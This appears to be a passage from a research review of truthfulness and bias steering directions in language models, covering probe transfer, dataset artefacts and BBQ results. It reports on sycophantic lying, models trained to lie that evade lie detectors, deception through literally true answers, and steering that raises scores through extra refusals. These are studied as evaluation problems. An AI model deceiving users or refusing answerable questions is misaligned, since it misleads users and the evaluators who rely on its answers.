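This result counts against methods without labels more than against the difference of means. The effect of a randomly placed word averages out in the difference of means, but not in representation engineering without labels.

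Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without planting anything. They trained CCS on statements and their negations and reached a low loss, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation.

### Transfer between kinds of falsehood

To compare several kinds of truth and lying, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built datasets for five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four, each with about 1,200 statements. The ethical dataset has 4,000 short examples from an earlier dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai used the same five datasets to study truthfulness, so their findings on it concern statements of this kind, not answers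 to misleading questions.

In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of the five sets had high AUCs on the others (chance is 0.5). One model wrote every set except the ethical one, so shared patterns in that model's writing could explain some of the transfer. Transfer to and from the ethical set is therefore better evidence. The probes also transferred to some but not all earlier tests of deception.

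Two further sets separate truth from honesty. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a made-up user had claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as *sycophantic lying*. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted its true statements as lies, because users would expect false ones.

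Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUC of only about 0.55 on these sets. This fits neither a probe for literal truth, which would score near 0 on the dishonest-person set because the labels are reversed, nor a probe for honesty towards the user, which would score near 1.

In the reverse test, a probe trained on the dishonest-person set had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which would become about 0.72 if the probe's sign were flipped. Some information about literal truth therefore remains in the activations when the model is told to pretend, but along a direction that only partly matches the usual one.

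A single probe trained on all the sets together scored high on every set. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside more specific ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth can miss the general ones. However, a probe could also score high on every set without a general truth direction. If truth moves activations by (1, 0) in one domain and by (0, 1) in another, the direction (1, 1) separates true from false in both, although the two shifts have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility and warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

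In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found that more varied training helps. Training on more than 40 datasets gave better transfer than training on one.

To test for domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on each domain. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) also argue against a single direction. In several families of models, they identify *cones* (sets of directions closed under positive combinations) that affect truth-related behaviour.

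### Comparing directions by their scores

Two truth directions can look unrelated even when they classify alike. Across pairs of datasets, Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. A version weighted by the covariance matrix *C* of the test data explained 98%:

*w₁ᵀCw₂* / √(*w₁ᵀCw₁* · *w₂ᵀCw₂*)

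This expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is the quantity CCA maximises. The close fit is less surprising given that a probe trained on the test domain already separates true from false almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well.

The measure still corrects a common mistake, which is to compare probes by their ordinary cosine, where differences count equally in every dimension. The activations had 8,192 entries, but fewer than 100 dimensions contained most of their variation, so two probes can differ a great deal in the remaining dimensions without ranking the statements differently.

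### The effect of later training

Probes detected sycophantic lying better in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, than in the chat versions. Probes trained on the four sets written by Gemini had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves the representation of sycophancy away from those of other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The two changes occur together, but the comparison doesn't establish that one causes the other.

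Therefore, a steering direction from a base model may not suit its chat version, and pairs of true and false facts are a poor source for a direction that reduces sycophancy.

### Good detectors that steer badly

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B on questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and subtracted the wrong answer's log-probability from the correct answer's. Directions specific to one domain increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. An increase of 0.05 makes the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one.

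They suspect that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. The helpful directions worked mainly when the model already preferred the correct answer, so they strengthened existing knowledge but rarely corrected a wrong answer.

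These effects are much smaller than those Marks and Tegmark reported, but the experiments measure different things. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model labelled a statement in its prompt. For SimpleQA, a direction has to help the model choose the right name or date, and changing how the model judges a finished statement doesn't supply a fact it can't recall.

### Layers, instructions and harder statements

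The two-direction account also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one, whose share declined.

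The transfer results match the earlier dot product. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it nearly always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. It became accurate on them only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger and colleagues had observed a stage of the model's processing, not a universal property. The formula can still hold in every layer if the lengths of *g* and *r* change with depth.

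A researcher who chose layer 4 for its near-perfect accuracy on affirmative statements would therefore get a direction that reverses on negated ones. Testing the direction on held-out negated statements would reveal the problem.

Truthfulness directions also depend on the instructions in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For statements that depend on one or two facts, the two kinds of prompt gave almost perpendicular directions. Ordinary cosines can be misleading, as Ying and colleagues found, but transfer between the two kinds of prompt also dropped sharply in some layers. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without instructions, but with instructions their average AUC on those facts was 0.96.

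A clearer limit is that probes trained on simple statements can fail on harder ones. One task asked whether exactly two of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on this task had an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on the same task. Performance began to break down with lists of three. Longer lists also make the statements longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. Either way, a direction from trivia questions is a doubtful basis for making a model more accurate in multi-step reasoning.

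### Rewording the same facts

If activations encode whether a fact is true, rewording the fact should make little difference. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding typing errors, negating statements, changing the word order and translating the text into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model.

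For Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers initially separated simple true and false statements with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the text became less familiar, whether the method was a linear probe, a neural network or the model's own true-or-false answers. The same drop occurred across ten models from four families. It also occurred on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge can't fully explain it.

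Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, and even these separated true and false statements less well, so the decline was not just a failure of an old direction to transfer. Some alterations, such as heavy typing errors, may have made the facts hard to read, as they could for a person. Still, a direction will probably work less well on unusual text than demonstration pairs in clean, familiar prose suggest.

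### What the example sets contain

Directions for truthful answers often come from question-and-answer datasets, whose artefacts are harder to control than those of a sentence template. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, people supplied the factual answers and ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones, so the answers in every pair differ in authorship as well as truthfulness. They can also differ in form. For a question about which of two magazines started first, the factual answer is only a name, "Arthur's Magazine", while the hallucinated one is a sentence, "First for Women was started first."

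By the earlier formula for artefacts, a difference of means from such pairs would include the full shift between a human-written fragment and a machine-written sentence. If researchers read the activation at the last token, they would also compare the end of a name with a full stop. SEA's modest gain on TruthfulQA came from HaluEval pairs. SEA discards such constant shifts, but not format differences that depend on the question, such as whether a name or a "yes" would be enough to answer it.

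*TruthfulQA* has a different weakness. Its questions invite common misconceptions, so a false answer tends to assert the misconception and a true one may deny it. Suppose half of the true answers contain a negation and none of the false ones do. Add a term *pa* to the two-direction formula, so that affirmative answers shift by *a* and negated ones by −*a*, whether or not they are true. The average of *p* is then 0 for true answers and 1 for false ones, and the difference of means is

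2*g* + *r* − *a*

The imbalance leaves part of the reversing direction in place and adds a shift towards negation that is unrelated to truth. Steering along this vector could make a model deny more claims, which would raise its score on questions about misconceptions and lower it on questions where the right answer is "yes".

Refusals are another shortcut. Since they count as truthful, a direction for caution can raise the truthfulness score without adding any knowledge.

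A simple check is to train a classifier on the answers alone, using their length, negation and hedging. Whether an answer is correct usually depends on the question, so accuracy well above chance comes mostly from how people wrote the answers. Researchers can then remove the pairs the classifier labels most confidently, recompute the direction and measure how much of the steering effect remains.

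The same check would help interpret results within a single dataset. Haller and colleagues' neural network had an AUC of at least 0.75 on the original TruthfulQA answers. Because it was trained on other answers from the same set, it could have relied on both these cues and truth.

### What else a truth direction may track

A direction that passes these checks may still track a property closely related to truth rather than truth itself. The table lists four such properties, each with a case where it differs from truth.

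| Alternative | Where it differs from truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | Negated translations, whose truth and probability correlate at −0.89 | Probes for probability did worse than chance on sets of this kind |
| The model's belief | Hallucinations that come from learned associations | Internal processing resembles that of correct recall |
| Common opinion | Reviews with a random opinion from a trusted character | Unsupervised probes followed the opinion |
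| Appearing honest | Statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest | Truth probes had an AUC of about 0.55 |

*Probability of the text.* After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most likely statement is false. A direction for probability must therefore fail on either affirmative or negated statements. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer to negated translations, so probability can't be all that their directions capture. It may still be part of what they capture, because the direction for likely text strongly affected the model's answers.

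A truthfulness direction may capture what the model believes, which differs from the truth when the model is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that some hallucinations arise from associations learned in training, and that the model processes them much as it processes correct facts. Internal states would then mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. Steering along such a direction could discourage guessing, but it would leave confident errors unchanged or even strengthen them.

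Directions may not track belief reliably either. *Did you lie?* describes 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believe, and their written reasoning gives evidence of the belief. It reports that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. These detectors may therefore be partly picking up the instruction to lie.

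Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. Farquhar and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding a character called Alice to the film reviews. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a random opinion of the review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion and no longer predicted whether the review was positive.

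That experiment used opinions about reviews and probes trained without labels, so it doesn't settle the question for facts. A more direct test would be to compute a difference-of-means direction from statements about uncontroversial facts, then apply it to popular misconceptions paired with corrections of the same length and polarity. If the direction captured common opinion, it would rank the misconceptions above their corrections.

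*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) presents a one-layer model that learned to separate true from false statements because true statements in its training text tended to appear with other true ones. If large models learn truth in the same way, they could group a misconception with true statements when people often repeat it in otherwise accurate text.

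*Appearing honest.* Ying and colleagues' dishonest-person set separates the truth of a statement from what the user expects, and their probes tracked neither well. Literally true answers can also mislead. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. A direction that captured literal truth perfectly would still give such answers a high score.

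## What bias directions capture

Steering against social bias can make a model's answers less stereotyped, but there is less evidence that bias directions capture bias than there is that truthfulness directions capture truth. A common test uses questions that offer "unknown" as an answer, so a direction can appear to reduce prejudice when it only changes how often the model chooses "unknown". Researchers had a similar problem with word embeddings, which represent each word as a single fixed vector.

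### A gender direction from ten word pairs

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional word embedding trained on Google News articles. For each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", they subtracted one word's vector from the other's. They then took the first principal component of the differences without centring them, which is the same calculation as in representation engineering. This component explained far more of the variation than any other.

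The direction represents gender, not bias. A gendered word like "queen" should have a component along it, so Bolukbasi and colleagues measured bias by the components of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Their main method removes those components, then places the two words of each gendered pair at equal distances from every neutral word. Most crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before this change and 6% afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

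The choice of word pair affected how much stereotype the direction captured. When Bolukbasi and colleagues classified words with one pair at a time, "Mary" and "John" correctly sorted 75% of the words that are gendered by definition and 87% of the stereotyped ones. For "female" and "male", the figures were 84% and 75%. Bolukbasi and colleagues also note that the vector differences for different pairs aren't parallel, partly because words have other meanings, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

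### What remained after removing the direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias information remained after debiasing. They took the 500 neutral words with the strongest female bias in the original embedding and the 500 with the strongest male bias, then sorted them into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after debiasing, compared with 98.3% before. Accuracy was higher, at 96.5%, with another debiasing method, which is designed to confine gender to one entry of each vector during training.

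This is consistent with the earlier result that projecting out a difference of means leaves nothing for a linear classifier to find, because that result applies only when the difference removed is between the two groups being classified. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a direction computed from words like "she" and "he", while Gonen and Goldberg classified words like "nurse" and "captain". If the average difference between the stereotyped groups has a cosine of 0.6 with the gender direction, removing that direction leaves 80% of the difference's length.

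The words in these tests were the most biased in the vocabulary, so typical words would be harder to classify. Even so, a method always scores well when bias is measured along the direction it has just removed. After the removal, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

### How much depends on the seed words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of such seed words from 18 papers and tested them on embeddings trained on news, Wikipedia and book reviews. In one test, they measured how close six sets of female words were to a group of unpleasant words. The sets gave consistent results for reviews of romance novels, but the results for reviews of history and biography varied so widely that a researcher could reach different conclusions about the two genres depending on the set.

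Some seed sets already contained the bias they were meant to measure. A set for domestic work included "mom", and a set for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". Seven of the 18 papers reused seeds from earlier work, which can carry such choices into new studies.

Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled the partners across the gender pairs, so that "mother" might be paired with "son" instead of "father". The first principal component then no longer dominated. Shuffling the social class pairs had the opposite effect and produced a component that explained more of the variation.

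Shuffling the pairings can't affect a difference of means, because the average of each side stays the same. It changes only the variation of the individual differences, which the principal component also depends on. Changing the seed words can alter both the difference of means and this variation.

### How SEA uses BBQ

*BBQ* contains 58,492 questions built from 325 templates. Each template describes two people from different social groups and asks both a negative question, such as who is bad at maths, and its opposite. In the ambiguous version, like the concert-hall example at the start, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is always correct. The disambiguated version adds the missing facts, so the correct answer is always one of the two people.

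For spectral editing of activations (SEA), Qiu and colleagues used only the 29,246 disambiguated questions. In their example, Anne Jensen asks for payment in cash because she is undocumented, Juana Contreras completes her tax form, and the question is who is a citizen. The positive demonstration ends with "Juana Contreras" and the negative one with "Anne Jensen". The same instruction to treat people equally and the same four worked examples come before both demonstrations.

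These two demonstrations differ in correctness as well as stereotype. In every BBQ template, the correct answer matches the stereotype in exactly half of the disambiguated questions. If the negative demonstration always names the wrong person, stereotyped answers appear about equally often in the positive and negative demonstrations of a random sample of pairs. Stereotype then has a coefficient near zero in the earlier formula for artefacts, and correctness has a coefficient of 1. A method trained on these pairs would therefore learn to find the person the text supports, which may reduce bias indirectly.

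The questions were also split randomly into training and test sets. With about 90 disambiguated questions per template, nearly every template must have contributed to both sets, so the test shows little about whether the results hold for new situations or groups.

### Better answers or fewer "unknown" answers?

On Llama 2 7B Chat, linear SEA raised accuracy from 43.02% to 43.80%, about 41 more correct answers out of 5,246. The best non-linear version reached 56.17%, about 690 more correct answers than the unedited model. But "unknown" answers fell from 19.6% to 8.1%, and on these questions answering "unknown" less often can only help accuracy.

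The fourth column of the table gives accuracy divided by the share of answers that name a person, which helps to separate the two effects. The table includes stereotyped answers only for questions where the correct answer contradicts the stereotype. A bias score of zero means no overall tendency towards stereotypes.

| Method | Accuracy | "Unknown" | Accuracy when naming a person | Stereotyped answers | Bias score |
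|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.0% | 19.6% | 53.5% | 52.0% | 5.8% |
| Linear SEA | 43.8% | 18.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% | 6.1% |
| Non-linear, ELU | 46.6% | 14.3% | 54.3% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| Non-linear, tanh | 48.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 7.3% |
| Non-linear, squared exponential | 56.2% | 8.1% | 61.1% | 42.6% | 2.0% |
| Light fine-tuning | 44.7% | 27.0% | 61.3% | 40.4% | 4.3% |

For the ELU and tanh versions, nearly all of the gain comes from avoiding "unknown". They barely improved at choosing between the two people, and their bias scores rose. The squared-exponential version did improve at choosing. If it had only reduced "unknown" answers to 8.1%, with the same 53.5% accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been about 49%, which suggests that avoiding "unknown" accounts for roughly 6 of the 13 points gained. It could account for more if the questions that no longer got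 an "unknown" answer were unusually easy.

The fall in stereotyped answers from 52.0% to 42.6% would be strong evidence against the rival explanation if the figure were a share of all answers to those questions, as Qiu and colleagues define it, because avoiding "unknown" could not lower that share. But if there are equal numbers of questions for and against the stereotype, and "unknown" is equally common in both, that definition implies a bias score of about 36% for the unedited model, not 5.8%. Treating the figure as a share of the answers that name a person gives about 11%, which is closer.

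On that second reading, much of the fall is a general improvement in accuracy. Wrong choices between the two people fell from 46.5% to 38.9% across all questions, and from 52.0% to 42.6% on questions where the stereotype was wrong. The gap between these rates shrank from 5.5 points to 3.7, which is modest evidence of a specific reduction in stereotyping.

Results on other models also suggest that a drop in "unknown" answers does not fully explain the accuracy gains. On Llama 2 70B Chat, non-linear SEA raised accuracy from 45.9% to 58.0%, while "unknown" answers fell only from 17.5% to 13.4%. On Gemma 7B, accuracy rose by 3.7 points with almost no change in "unknown" answers. On Gemma 2B, however, accuracy rose by 2.7 points while stereotyped answers stayed at about 52.5%.

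It is less clear that the demonstrations caused the improvement. The squared-exponential function and its published inverse change activations even if the projections do nothing. A useful control would apply the function and its inverse without any projection. If accuracy still rose to 56%, the improvement would not be due to the directions.

### The cost of the non-linear edit

The squared-exponential version also damaged unrelated abilities:

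| Test | Unedited | Linear SEA for bias | Non-linear SEA for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 22.8 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 22.4 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 31.7 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.5 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 51.2 | 52.6 | 56.4 |

The model lost about a third of its correct answers on Natural Questions. The improvements on ToxiGen and CrowS-Pairs are some evidence that the edit affects more than how the model responds to BBQ's format. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The model gave the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 64.2% of pairs before the edit and 58.0% after it, where 50% means no preference. But an edit that only made the model's probabilities noisier would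 also tend to move this figure towards 50%.

### Why both kinds of question matter

Using only disambiguated questions hides the harm of answering too readily. If SEA also makes a model avoid "unknown" when the text doesn't contain the answer, the model will make unsupported guesses about people. *BBQ* reports that wrong guesses on ambiguous questions matched the stereotype 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

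Using only ambiguous questions creates the opposite problem. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out that a model that always chose "unknown" would appear unbiased. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026), which combines several models instead of steering one, still leaves out the disambiguated questions to separate bias from reasoning. A steering direction that makes a model decline to answer could score perfectly on such a test.

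The remedy is to report both results, as *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) does for questions on gender, nationality and religion. If results rise on one kind of question and fall equally on the other, that would suggest a change in willingness to answer, while a rise on both would be much better evidence of reduced bias.

### Recent steering against social bias

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed a steering vector for Mistral 7B Instruct for each of eight social categories in BBQ. Each vector came from 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter, with the less stereotyped answer as the positive one. On 600 test questions per category, the vectors improved accuracy by 12.8% on average, compared with 8.9% for an instruction to be fair and 6.2% for fine-tuning.

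The vectors may partly reflect the answer letters. They are uncentred principal components, so flipping the sign of any difference leaves them unchanged. Balancing the letters would remove their average effect but not their variance, so a difference between "A" and "B" could still dominate the component. But a preference for one letter alone wouldn't raise accuracy on a test with balanced answers, so the gain suggests that the vectors contain something more.

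The main results give one accuracy for each category, so it is hard to rule out that steering makes the model decline to answer more often. In the printed example, police have stopped a car with two men in it, and steering changes the answer about who was driving from "David Li" to "Can't answer", which is correct because the question is ambiguous. But suppose steering raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 40% to 80% and lowered it on disambiguated ones from 80% to 65%. On a test with equal numbers of both, accuracy would rise from 60% to 72.5%, even though the model had become worse at using the facts it was given.

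The vectors transferred less well to other tests. They improved results by 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias, which uses sentence completions and multiple-choice questions with adversarial prompts, and by 1% on StereoSet, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and other sentences. These tests change the format more than the social groups, and the vectors came from pairs about the same broad categories. The steering strength that worked best on the BBQ validation questions also lowered the score on a subset of MMLU by 3.8%.

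In their later paper on the *Dialz* toolkit, Siddique and colleagues tested open-ended text. They steered the same model with separate vectors for race, gender and religion on 150 prompts designed to elicit stereotypes. GPT-4o then rated the responses from 1 (least stereotyped) to 10:

| Category | Unsteered | Instruction to be fair | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
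| Gender | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Religion | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

These effects are large, but a direction for refusal could also produce them. The printed prompt is for a story about a stereotypical Black man, and the steered model declines and explains why stereotypes are harmful, which may be a good response to this request. Prompts for ordinary stories about people from the same groups would distinguish less bias from more refusal. A less biased model should write the stories without stereotypes, while a model more prone to refuse may not write them at all.

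Neither paper's main comparison holds out an entire social group. *BBQ* covers only biases in US English-speaking contexts, so a stricter test would apply the vectors to groups and stereotypes from another culture, for example with *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for India. *BharatBBQ*'s bias score for disambiguated questions excludes "unknown" answers as question-answering failures, so researchers would also need to report how often these answers occur.

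### Why bias may be several directions

A model's bias can differ between stereotypes about the same group. *BBQ* reports that UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from 2020, associated Black people with criminality more than with anger or violence. Its results also differed between the labels "Black" and "African American". Across the models tested, bias about physical appearance was much stronger than bias about race or sexual orientation. These differences make a single direction for all bias less plausible, but they are differences in behaviour, so they don't prove that the model uses different directions.

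A stereotype also links a group to a trait, so the stereotyped answer depends on the question. For the stereotype that girls are bad at maths, it is "the girl" when the question asks who is bad at maths and "the boy" when it asks who is good. Let *γ* be +1 if the answer names the girl and −1 if it names the boy, and let *p* be +1 for the negative question and −1 for its opposite. The stereotyped answer is the one for which *γp* = +1. If naming the girl shifts activations by *γa*, and matching the stereotype shifts them by *γpq*, then subtracting the stereotyped answer from the other one gives

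−2*pa* − 2*q*

The difference of means is −2*q* when there are equal numbers of both questions, because *a* cancels. With only negative questions, the difference is −2(*a* + *q*), so steering would also make the model less likely to name girls in general. Balanced questions avoid this, but they can isolate a stereotype direction only if the model represents agreement with the stereotype consistently.

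### What an average over groups represents

Suppose a researcher computes a bias direction of length 1 for each of eight social categories and averages them. If every two directions have a cosine of *ρ*, the average has a cosine of

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/8)

with each one. This is 0.91 for *ρ* = 0.8, 0.62 for *ρ* = 0.3 and 0.35 for *ρ* = 0. If the directions are perpendicular, the average contains only an eighth of each category's shift. Restoring the full shifts would require a vector 2.8 times as long as any one of them, which increases the risk of degrading the text.

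A random sample of questions also gives the categories unequal weights. Sexual orientation has 864 of BBQ's more than 58,000 questions, so a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about 15 on that topic. The resulting direction mostly represents the larger categories, and an improvement in average accuracy could hide a failure on the smaller ones.

Averaging can also increase an artefact's share of the direction. Suppose each category's direction combines a shift of length 1 specific to that category with a shift of length 0.5 towards declining to answer, and that all these shifts are perpendicular. Declining then makes up 20% of the squared length of each direction. In the average of eight, the specific shifts shrink to a combined length of 0.35 while the shift towards declining stays at 0.5, so declining makes up 67% of the squared length.

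Such a vector would probably transfer to a ninth category on ambiguous questions, because declining to answer them is correct whichever group they mention. Leaving out one category at a time is therefore a convincing test only if the test includes disambiguated questions, where the same vector would lower accuracy.
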